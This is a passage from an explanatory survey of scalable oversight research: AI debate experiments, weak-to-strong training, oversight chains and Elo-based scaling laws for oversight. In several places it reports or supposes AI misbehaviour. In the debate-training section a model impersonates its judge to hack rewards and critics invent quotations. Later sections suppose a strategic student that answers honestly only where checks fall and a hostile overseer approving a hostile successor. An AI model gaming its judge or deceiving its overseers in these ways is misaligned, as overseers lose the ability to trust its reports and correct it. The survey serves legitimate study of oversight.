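| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes are indistinguishable from zero. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In training, approving a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a right one.

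The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern. The first two pairs have almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but the critic helped only one of them. The third has the largest gap of the code pairs and gained nothing.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

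They also varied the gap directly by giving the first pair's debates to a judge as large as the debaters. With a critic, the smaller judge did about as well as the larger one, scoring 0.833 against 0.837. Without a critic, the smaller judge scored 0.692 and the larger one 0.805, so the critic added 14 points for the smaller judge and 3 for the larger. But part of the 14-point gain came from the wording of the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the smaller judge's verdicts when it had no critic and cut the gain to 7.3 points.

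### Ten discoveries, judged by people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online for five experiments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments:

- supersonic aircraft
- 3D-printed organs
- controlled nuclear fusion
- working quantum computers
- spacecraft that carry civilians
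- mirror-image biological molecules
- lab-grown embryo models
- exascale supercomputers
- images of black holes
- planets around other stars

Each topic had ten pairs of statements, and each pair had one true statement and one false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. In the main debate experiment, participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

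With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is modest. At first, 38 of the 92 people chose correctly, and after the debate 53 did, but 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. When several people voted after the debate, with confident votes counting for more, the group was right 65.3% of the time.

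Models judged the same debates.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Two other small open models also became less accurate.

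The paper's title refers to improvement rather than to which judges were more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell six points but remained far higher than the human judges'. Many of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debates gave them little new information.

Carro and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by instructing models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered their accuracy before the debate to about half. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4's. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model following that prompt may not behave like one that is sincerely mistaken.

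Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the capability gap is neither very small nor very large, which would also fit the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues. The human judges in their study fit this pattern less well, because they were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than any of the model judges, yet they improved the most. People and models differ in more than capability, so it may be a mistake to rank them on one scale.

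### Training against a weaker judge

Training a model on a judge's verdicts gives it thousands of chances to learn the judge's weaknesses, and the judge's accuracy on finished debates doesn't show what happens then. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A fixed judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, supplied the rewards. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The researchers used the true answers only for evaluation.

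Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

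The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and the model learned to fool it sooner. Adding a turn in which the solver answered the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with a single critique. In this case, more debate partly made up for the weaker judge.

The debates themselves were less reassuring, because with the weakened judge the critic often invented quotations and errors, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Debate also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a 150-word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

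### When the judge is the previous model

In an oversight chain, people might judge only the first debates. At later stages, the previous model would judge debates between copies of the new one. Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 is close to this arrangement, and the critic helped a lot, although the judge could solve fewer than half as many puzzles as the debaters. In a similar pairing, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging the later Opus 4.5, debate seems to have done some harm.

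The two experiments differ in ways that may matter more than the size of the gap. The critic of Opus 4.6's answers could agree when an answer was correct, and the judge could check an objection against the puzzle. In the debates about discoveries, one copy of Opus 4.5 always had to defend a falsehood, and the judge could test the claims only against its own knowledge. A chain is probably more reliable where the old model can verify a specific objection from the new one. Carro and colleagues warn against assuming that the benefits they found for people extend to fully automated training.

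A small capability gap between one model and the next doesn't guarantee that debate will be useful, because a critic that is barely better than the judge will find few errors the judge would miss. This limitation does no harm if the judge is already reliable, but if both models make the same mistakes, neither will detect them.

Adding more copies of the judge doesn't solve this. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told to hold true beliefs and others false ones. During discussion, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels that mixed models and personas, they abandoned a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%. A developer who wants a panel to catch errors therefore has some reason to use different models, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that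 of the personas.

### Short debates and known answers

Irving told 80,000 Hours that "we're not in the right regime yet" because current models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of adversarial argument. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points, and he expects a superintelligent model to manage this too.

The experiments fit his description. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and almost none from rebuttals. The extra turn that helped during training made the exchange only three turns long, whereas the dispute over a million numbers took 20 rounds. Current experiments mostly measure the value of one good critique. They can't show whether a long debate lets a judge oversee a vastly more capable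 system, or how often obfuscated arguments would make such a debate fail.

They don't reveal a maximum gap either. Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash judge a model that solved five times as many puzzles, and failed to help gpt-oss-20B judge one that was less than nine points ahead. (In a separate study of oversight games, debate's success rate did fall as the gap in Elo ratings grew.)

The researchers could grade all these verdicts because they had the answers. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains the standard design, *sandwiching*, in which a non-expert uses an AI and an oversight method, and researchers check whether the result matches an expert's. If it does, the same method might help an expert perform above expert level, but that is an extrapolation. Researchers can also use hidden tests to grade programs that no person could judge by reading. But where such tests exist, developers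 can train on them directly and don't need debate.

A developer at a late stage would have no correct answers to compare with. In the mathematics experiment, such a developer would have seen rewards rise and had no direct way to tell that accuracy was falling. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance that the critic is more accurate than the judge, but this requires a set of correctly marked examples.

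The reference answers used to score a debate experiment can be wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate appeared to make judges approve 90% of the incorrect programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposed answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty instructions and tests. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. In one, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test was written for nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed with them, so their answer failed the test. The researchers could correct the task because they could still work out the right answer themselves.

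## How much can a strong model learn from a weak supervisor?

Amplification and debate are meant to help the overseer reach better verdicts. Weak-to-strong training instead uses the flawed verdicts an overseer can already give, and relies on the stronger model to generalise beyond their mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in December 2023, with a small model standing in for the human overseer and a large one for the superhuman system.

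### Small models in place of people

The experiment has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers to some task. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label a fresh set of questions. It gets some of them wrong.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

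The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

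A student can have a good PGR and still fall far short of its ceiling. If the ceiling were 95% instead of 80%, a PGR of 60% would leave the student 14 points below it instead of 8. PGR also doesn't show whether the training helped. If the ceiling is 80% and the large model could already score 75% before fine-tuning, the weak labels lowered its score to 72%, yet PGR is still 60%. On chess puzzles, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes scored lower than the same model without fine-tuning.

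Developers need correct answers to find the ceiling, so they can compute PGR only on tasks that somebody can already mark. (AI agents have since managed to raise it on such tasks.)

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They used three kinds of task: 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense; chess puzzles that ask for the best move; and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. RLHF uses a reward model's predictions as its training signal.

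| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student under the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even across the widest gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | PGR fell |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stayed low |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the effect of the capability gap depended on the task. On language questions, performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor, so a developer with a given student still gains from a better supervisor. On chess, supervising the student through a series of intermediate-sized models helped.

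The poor result on reward modelling matters most for oversight, because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Overtraining caused part of the trouble. When the gap was large, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then began to fall during the first pass through the data, as the student started to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points to PGR on reward modelling and about 15 on language questions, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

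### Letting the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning penalises the student for departing from a label even when the label is wrong. The *auxiliary confidence loss* changes the target that the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

Say the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 30% and the student puts it at 90%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 30%. Here α is the weight on the student's own answer, which counts as 100%. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100% = 65%, so the student becomes less sure but keeps its answer. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 82.5%. Training starts with α at zero and raises it gradually, so the student first learns from the supervisor's labels what the task is.

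Adding an auxiliary confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Burns and colleagues reported that GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The method rounds the student's answers so that exactly half of each batch come out as "yes", which makes sense only if the developer knows how common each answer should be. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also strengthens the student's existing leanings, so it helps only if the student's confident disagreements with the supervisor are usually right.

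### Why the student can beat its teacher

The usual explanation for how a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor is that the supervisor's labels don't have to teach it the task. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether a program does what the user asked, so the labels need only be good enough to pick out that concept from its other concepts.

Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Fine-tuning a large model on the flawed weak labels made it easier for probes to identify the correct answers. On a set of language tasks, probes trained on correct answers averaged 72% accuracy on the original model, and new probes trained the same way averaged 78% on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82%.

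*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives the best-known mathematical account, the misfit inequality:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

The misfit is how far the student's answers remain from the teacher's labels after training, and ε is a residual term. If ε is small, the student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit.

Suppose the true answers to two questions are both 0. The teacher answers 3 and 4, so its squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. The student can vary its answer to question one, but it can only learn to answer 0 to question two. The closest it can get to the teacher's labels is 3 and 0. Its misfit to those labels is 16 and its error is 9, which is exactly 25 − 16. The student has a lower error than the teacher because it can't copy the teacher's mistake on question two.

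The simplest version of the theorem, in which ε vanishes, assumes that:

- error means squared error
- an average of any two functions the student can learn is also one it can learn (convexity)
- the truth is among the functions the student can learn (realizability)
- the student finds the closest fit to the teacher's labels

Suppose instead that the true answer to question two is 4, not 0. The teacher is then right about it, so its error is only 9, while the student's is 9 + 16 = 25. The misfit is still 16, but realizability fails and ε has to be at least 32. The teacher's labels and the student's answers haven't changed, so nobody could tell from them whether the student had got better or much worse. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for linear learners. Even unlimited unlabelled data can't show whether such a student has improved unless the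 developer knows something more about the truth.

Later work has relaxed the other assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to the error measures common in classification, and partly relaxes convexity by letting the student combine several models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops both convexity and realizability by averaging over the randomness of training. It also gives an explicit formula for the residual, which vanishes if the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced it, instead of copying the quirks of its actual teacher. In one linear regression example, making the student large enough guarantees this. The analysis also favours students that make confident predictions, which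 fits the success of the confidence loss.

### Finding a feature or filtering out noise

Two theories from 2026 describe what happens during training, and they suggest different things about very wide gaps.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) develops the idea that labels elicit a feature the student already has. In their model, the correct reward for a response is a sum of parts, one for each task. Pretraining has narrowed the search for each part to an *s*-dimensional subspace of the *d*-dimensional space that describes responses, but it hasn't identified which direction within that subspace matters. The strong model produces responses that lie mostly in the subspace, and the weak model's scores for them reveal the direction.

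The number of scores needed grows roughly as *s* to the power 1.5 and doesn't depend on *d*. With *s* = 100 and *d* = 10,000, that is on the order of 1,000 scores, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while a learner without the head start would need on the order of 10,000. The strong model also keeps what it has learned about other tasks, as long as enough of its neurons serve them. But the weak model's error limits how accurately the strong model can find the direction. The proof is for two-layer networks with idealised inputs, and it assumes that pretraining has found the right subspace.

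Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student with no advantage over its teacher. Both are the same kind of linear model, and both train until they fit their data perfectly. The student can still outperform the teacher, but in many cases only if the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within a certain range. If there are too few, the student learns too little about the task, and if there are too many, it reproduces the teacher completely, including the noise. Within the range, the limited data acts as a bottleneck that lets through more of the signal than of the noise.

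In a second version, the student has more features than the teacher, and either the number of labels or the number of features can be the limiting factor. Whichever is scarcer filters out the teacher's error, and adding more of the other only makes the student's estimates less variable. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to large experiments on language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) saw something similar in a small neural network, which corrected nearly all of the teacher's errors early in training but reproduced them once it was trained to a perfect fit.

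If elicitation explains most of the gain, a student could in principle know far more than its teacher and still learn from it what to do. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, the student can only filter errors out of what the teacher knew. It can't supply knowledge that neither model has, so a wide gap would offer little extra. Real language models probably combine elicitation and filtering. In either case, the teacher needs to be mostly right in the direction that matters, and a systematic bias is much harder to remove than scattered mistakes.

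### Newer evidence on the size of the gap

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained one student, Qwen-14B, under two supervisors of very different ability, using questions from SciQ (science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and CosmosQA (common sense).

| Questions | Supervisor (accuracy) | Student's accuracy | PGR | PGR with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
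| SciQ | GPT-2 (64.7%) | 77.9% | 46% | 61% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B (83.8%) | 88.1% | 45% | 59% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 (64.9%) | 65.9% | 4% | −11% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B (78.9%) | 80.9% | 18% | 33% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 (67.2%) | 72.0% | 21% | 27% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B (79.1%) | 81.4% | 21% | 21% |

After plain fine-tuning, the size of the gap affected PGR on only one of the three sets. But on all three, the student with the better supervisor was 9 to 15 points more accurate, and accuracy is what an overseer cares about. The confidence loss, which did best across wide gaps in 2023, made the student worse than its supervisor on BoolQ when the supervisor was GPT-2.

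Lang and colleagues did better by training the student to predict whether it already knew the answer to a question, and using its own answer as the label when it predicted that it did. This raised PGR in all six pairings, to between 15% and 71%. But they needed other questions with correct answers to train the student to make this prediction.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026, first released in October 2025) studies open-ended replies to instructions. The method compares a small model before and after alignment training, and builds replies from the words that training made more likely. A larger model then learns from those replies. Gains were larger when the two models were closer in size. For example, a student with 7 billion parameters improved much more with a supervisor of the same size than with a supervisor of 1.5 billion.

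In the same experiments, however, going from 3 billion parameters to 7 billion brought a larger gain than going from 1.5 billion to 3 billion, although the student was at least twice the size of its supervisor in both cases. Larger students seem to gain more from the same kind of help.

Older methods did badly on this task. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.2 on two tests of instruction following before any of this training. Fine-tuning it on replies from an unaligned model with 3 billion parameters cut the score to 23.4, and a variant with the confidence loss reached only 25.3. The contrastive method raised it to 52.7. The method used to extract a signal from the weak model can evidently matter more than a moderate difference in model size.

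In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two stronger models. The student with a ceiling of 63.7% reached 60.7%, a PGR of 58%. The student with a ceiling of 74.9% reached 64.2%, a PGR of 42%. The stronger student was the better classifier but recovered a smaller share of its potential, so the result can look like good or bad news about the gap, depending on which measure is used.

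Size can also be a poor guide to which model is weaker. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model that had specialised in mathematics taught a larger one, whose score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 38.9 to 56.5, passing the small model's 51.8. But the small model was well ahead on these questions before training. The result shows that a student can overtake a specialist teacher, but it is weak evidence about overseers who start out less capable than the student.

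Supervisors often have to judge work unlike anything they learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this with image classifiers by training the supervisor on one kind of data and having it label another. The student did worse than its supervisor in 11 of 19 cases with corrupted images. People who oversee superhuman work would nearly always be judging something unlike what they learned from.

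Methods have improved since 2023, but according to *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), they still typically recover only part of the gap. Much of the newer work, such as *Trust Functions* (2026), tries to identify which weak labels to trust.

### Does the analogy hold for people?

A small model supervising a larger one may be an easier case than people supervising a superhuman system. One worry is that the superhuman student would learn to predict what its supervisor would say rather than what is true. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. But nobody had pretrained those students to predict small models, whereas future models will learn from enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that this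 difference may make their results look too good.

Li and Cai's theory adds to this worry. How well a linear student learns from a supervisor depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student can represent, as well as how large those errors are. In one of their examples, two supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6. A vastly more capable student could presumably represent almost any mistake a person makes, and so could copy it. It would then avoid human errors only if its training was short or its own knowledge led it to different answers.

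The student may also lack the concept that its overseer wants to elicit. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of language model pretraining checkpoints and found that the ability to outperform a weak supervisor appears through a fairly sharp transition. There is nothing suitable to elicit before that point, and students after it improve until the supervisor's bias prevents further gains.

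Stronger models should have more concepts, which is a reason for optimism. But the language models in the 2023 experiments had probably been trained on material much like their test questions, and the chess games in their pretraining data came only from players rated 1800 or higher, so they already had examples of the task done well. Nobody can give a model similar examples of superhuman safety judgments. The image experiment partly answers this concern, because both student models had learned from pictures without labels, and supervision from AlexNet could still elicit categories from them. It is much harder to know whether a superhuman system will have an equally convenient concept of "safe by human standards."

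Human errors may differ in kind from a small model's. People tend to be right about easy cases and wrong about hard ones, and many people make the same mistakes, so collecting more labels won't average them out. Burns and colleagues tested part of this by fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better than models without the fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language questions, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. To test the analogy more directly, Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model.

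All these objections concern honest mistakes. A strategic student with aims of its own might agree with its supervisor only on questions it expects someone to check. Its PGR would look excellent, because researchers can measure PGR only on questions with known answers.

Random checks can catch such a student if it can't tell which questions they cover. If it answers 50 of 1,000 questions dishonestly and the developer knows the correct answers to a random 100, the chance of missing all 50 is about 0.5%. The checks fail when the student can recognise which questions are too hard for people, because it can lie on those without risk. Burns and colleagues propose looking for signs of a good result that don't require knowing the correct answers, such as consistency across many versions of a question, but a capable student can also lie consistently.

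The confidence loss would make matters worse, because it gives the largest students' own answers up to three times the weight of the supervisor's label. This is dangerous unless the student is honest and better informed than the supervisor. An overseer would need independent evidence of honesty before giving a student that much weight, perhaps of the kind Christiano's informed oversight was meant to provide by inspecting the student's internal workings. The benchmark experiments can't supply that evidence, because their students had no apparent reason to deceive anyone.

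## Does splitting one large gap into smaller steps help?

If a strong model learns too little from a much weaker supervisor, developers can put models of intermediate ability between the two and let each one supervise the next. Every oversight chain depends on this working. Adding models makes each step easier, but it also means more steps, and a mistake at any stage can affect all the later ones. Researchers have tested the idea by training models in sequence and have tried to calculate the best number of steps.

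### Chess puzzles through intermediate models

Burns and colleagues tried splitting the gap on chess puzzles, where weak supervision had worked well across small gaps and badly across large ones. A small model labelled puzzles for a larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. With these intermediate models, accuracy kept rising as the gap grew, whereas it levelled off under direct supervision. The largest students gained the most.

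In preliminary runs on other tasks, the same method helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with reward modelling. Burns and colleagues thought this made sense, because the share of the gap recovered (PGR) hadn't fallen on those tasks as the gap grew.

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the ceilings are 70% for an intermediate model and 80% for the final student. If weak supervision recovers half of any gap, direct training takes the student to 70%. With the intermediate step, the intermediate model reaches 65%, and a student that learns from it reaches 72.5%. But if the two short steps recover only 30% each, the student reaches only 68.1%, below the 70% from direct training. And if every step, long or short, recovers only 10%, as was typical for reward modelling, the chain beats direct training by less than one point. So splitting the gap can help even when PGR doesn't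 depend on the size of the gap, but the benefit disappears if short steps have a much lower PGR than long ones.

*Trust Functions* reports a larger success with chess. A *trust function* is a small network that estimates from a teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's label is correct. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. The researchers began with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and used each trained student as the next teacher, up to a model of 14 billion. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each of three students solved.

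| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the smallest teacher, unfiltered labels | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered labels | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Direct from the smallest teacher, filtered labels | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Direct from an 8-billion teacher, filtered labels | – | – | 46.1 |
| Chain, filtered labels | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct answers | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

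For the largest student, filtering added 6 points and the chain added another 4.1. Without the filter, the chain added only 1 point. About half of the 4.1 points came from having a larger teacher, since direct training from the 8-billion-parameter model gave 46.1%. The other half came from using an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had been trained through the chain.

Filtered labels beat correct answers mostly because of which puzzles the filter chose. The students in the last row trained on the same number of puzzles, but the filter hadn't chosen those puzzles. When the researchers kept the filter's puzzles but replaced the small teacher's moves with the official answers, the largest student scored 43.6%, almost the same as the 44.1% it got from the teacher's moves.

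The first teacher solved only 6.9% of test puzzles, but 95% of the labels that the filter kept were right. The filter had to be very selective. At its usual accuracy, the teacher would have to attempt roughly 700,000 puzzles to produce the about 47,500 correct labels among the 50,000 used for training.

The filter also had to learn from puzzles with known answers, which an overseer at a late stage may not have. A filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions ranked a correct label above a wrong one 92% of the time on other sets. A filter trained on chess did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, when guessing would give 50%. Developers could perhaps train a filter on questions that people can mark and use it on harder questions of the same kind, but they couldn't assume it would work on a new kind of task.

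### Chains that lost to a single step

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found no benefit from intermediate models. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them word by word. The researchers started with an expert model of 0.5 billion parameters and compared eight chains of intermediate models with direct training from the same expert. Some chains included every available model size, and others skipped some sizes.

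All eight peaked lower than the direct method, mostly by about one percentage point. With the standard version, students of 14 billion parameters peaked at 76.8% when trained through a chain and 77.7% when trained directly, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. Reinforcement learning on the student itself beat every method that used a weak teacher.

The chess and distillation results don't necessarily conflict. Chess labels from a tiny model were mostly wrong, so a better intermediate teacher could improve on them a lot. In the distillation experiment, the small expert already passed on most of what the larger students could use, and each extra transfer seems to have lost a little. A developer would have to find out which case applied before adding stages.

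An intermediate overseer might also improve things other than accuracy. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) used a weaker model's labels to train stronger models to prefer harmless replies, while a second goal pulled them away from harmlessness. It then measured the share of the resulting damage that fell on cases the stronger model understood and the weaker one didn't, which it calls the *deception score*. In one set of experiments, the score was around 0.2 or higher, sometimes over 0.5, and it rose with the capability gap.

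Adding one intermediate model between the weak supervisor and the strongest student, Mistral-7B, raised accuracy and consistently lowered the deception score, but didn't eliminate deception. This is probably because the intermediate model understood some of the cases the first supervisor had missed. Training only on correct, confident labels, much like those a trust function tries to select, didn't lower the score. A good filter may therefore fix a teacher's mistakes without making the student behave well in cases the teacher doesn't understand.

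A second goal could most easily override the first where the teacher's labels are least reliable, even if the student isn't trying to hide anything, so "deception" may be too strong a word for this. The overseer still faces a similar problem, because the failures are concentrated where it is least able to detect them.

### When errors grow from stage to stage

These experiments had at most four transfers from one model to the next, and a real chain might need more. What happens then depends on how much of each overseer's error its successor inherits. Suppose an error-free overseer starts the chain, each stage introduces new errors on 2% of questions, and each model also picks up some multiple *a* of its overseer's error rate:

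new error rate = *a* × overseer's error rate + 2%

| *a* | Error rate after 12 stages |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 1.2 | 79% |

If students correct half of what their overseers get wrong, the error rate never exceeds 4%, however long the chain is. If they copy every error, the error rate rises by two points a stage. If they make existing errors even slightly worse, the errors compound until the chain is useless. Students that outperform their supervisors are encouraging because they must be correcting some errors. But a developer can measure *a*, the factor by which each stage multiplies inherited error, only on questions with known answers, and it may differ on other questions.

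This calculation considers only small differences in an overseer's accuracy. It does not cover a hostile overseer, which could approve a hostile successor on purpose, an error that no later stage would correct. The best-known mathematical model of an oversight chain assumes that every failure is of this kind.

### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each stage as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a more capable opponent, which they call Houdini. They use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win:

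chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

If the overseer and its opponent have equal ratings, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. That chance falls to 24% if the opponent is 200 points ahead and to 9% if it is 400 points ahead.

Every model has a general rating and two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Engels and colleagues model the relationship between general rating and game rating as a sloping line between two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play at all, so small improvements don't help. Above that level, each extra point of general rating adds a fixed number of points to the game rating, until the model plays as well as anyone can.

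They checked this shape with a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Weak models couldn't write a program that played well, better ones improved steadily, and models that had found the winning strategy couldn't improve any further.

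The researchers then had 14 models play four games that stand in for oversight. In Mafia, five villagers, who act as the overseers, try to identify one secret enemy among them. The enemy removes a player each night, and everyone votes to remove a suspect each day. Models with higher general ratings played both roles better, but performance rose faster with rating for villagers than for the enemy.

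In the three-round debate game, the judge was the overseer and won by picking the right answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, greater capability made little difference for judges or debaters. The estimates of how capability affects performance are rough because only 20 questions came from each set.

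Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed with the best number of intermediate steps when the final opponent was 400 general points above the first overseer. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for a code-review game called Backdoor Code and 9.4% for a simulation called Wargames.

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while players who act at random in the other games almost never win. The debate estimate is therefore hardly better than guessing, and a lucky guess wouldn't make the next model trustworthy. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a blog post about the same research, adds that success quickly falls to nearly zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, though according to the paper, debate settles at about 50% because the judge can still guess.

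### Multiplying the stages

Engels and colleagues call an oversight chain *nested scalable oversight* (NSO). An opponent that loses its game becomes the trusted overseer for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If two stages each have an 80% chance of success, the chain has a 64% chance.

The best number of steps depends on two gaps between the first overseer and the final opponent. The *general gap* is the difference in general rating, and the *domain gap* is the difference in skill at the oversight game. In the simplest case, one point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the general gap is then 500 and the domain gap is 300, the game favours the overseer by 200 points, so an overseer would beat an opponent of equal general ability 76% of the time.

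If the general gap is split into *n* equal steps, each opponent is 500/*n* general points stronger than its overseer. Its lead in the game is 500/*n* − 200.

| Steps | General gap per step | Opponent's lead in the game | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
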